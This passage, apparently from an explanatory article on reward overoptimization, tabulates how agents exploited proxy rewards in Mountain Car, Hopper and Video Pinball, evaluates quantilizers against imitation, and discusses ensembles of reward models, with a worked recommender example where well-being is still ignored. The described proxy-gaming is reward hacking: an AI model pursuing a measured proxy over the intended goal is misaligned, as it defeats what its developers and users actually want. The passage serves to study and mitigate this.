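| Task | Proxy | Behaviour under full optimization | Quantilizers compared with plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish | Somewhat worse |
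| Hopper | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better with q at 0.01, otherwise similar |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

The quantilizers did better than full optimization on all three tasks, but better than imitation on only one. The theoretical guarantee applied only to Video Pinball, where they did not improve on imitation. Carey notes that the quantilizers had to learn from a sample of attempts and could only approximate the ideal choice. Video Pinball had 380 recorded games, so the top 1% was about four games, compared with about 38 attempts for Hopper.

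### Several reward models at once

A developer can also train several reward models and require an answer to score well on all of them, for instance by using their lowest score as the reward. If each of five models has an independent 1% chance of overrating a bad answer, the chance that all five overrate it is one in ten billion. Neth cites a 2023 paper in which Coste and colleagues report that using sets of reward models helps reduce overoptimization.

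Using several reward models works against errors that differ from one model to the next. Neth points out that a whole set of proxies can still leave out something that people cannot measure. Five reward models trained on photographs of apartments will all ignore noise, and their agreement may give the developer false confidence.

A set of reward models is more useful if its members leave out different attributes. Suppose the recommender has two reward models and maximizes the lower of their scores. One model counts revenue and engagement, and the other counts engagement and diversity. Engagement ends at 8.2, and revenue and diversity at 4.1 each. True utility is 16.3, compared with 14.1 under the first reward model alone, because diversity no longer falls to zero. Well-being still falls to zero because neither model counts it.
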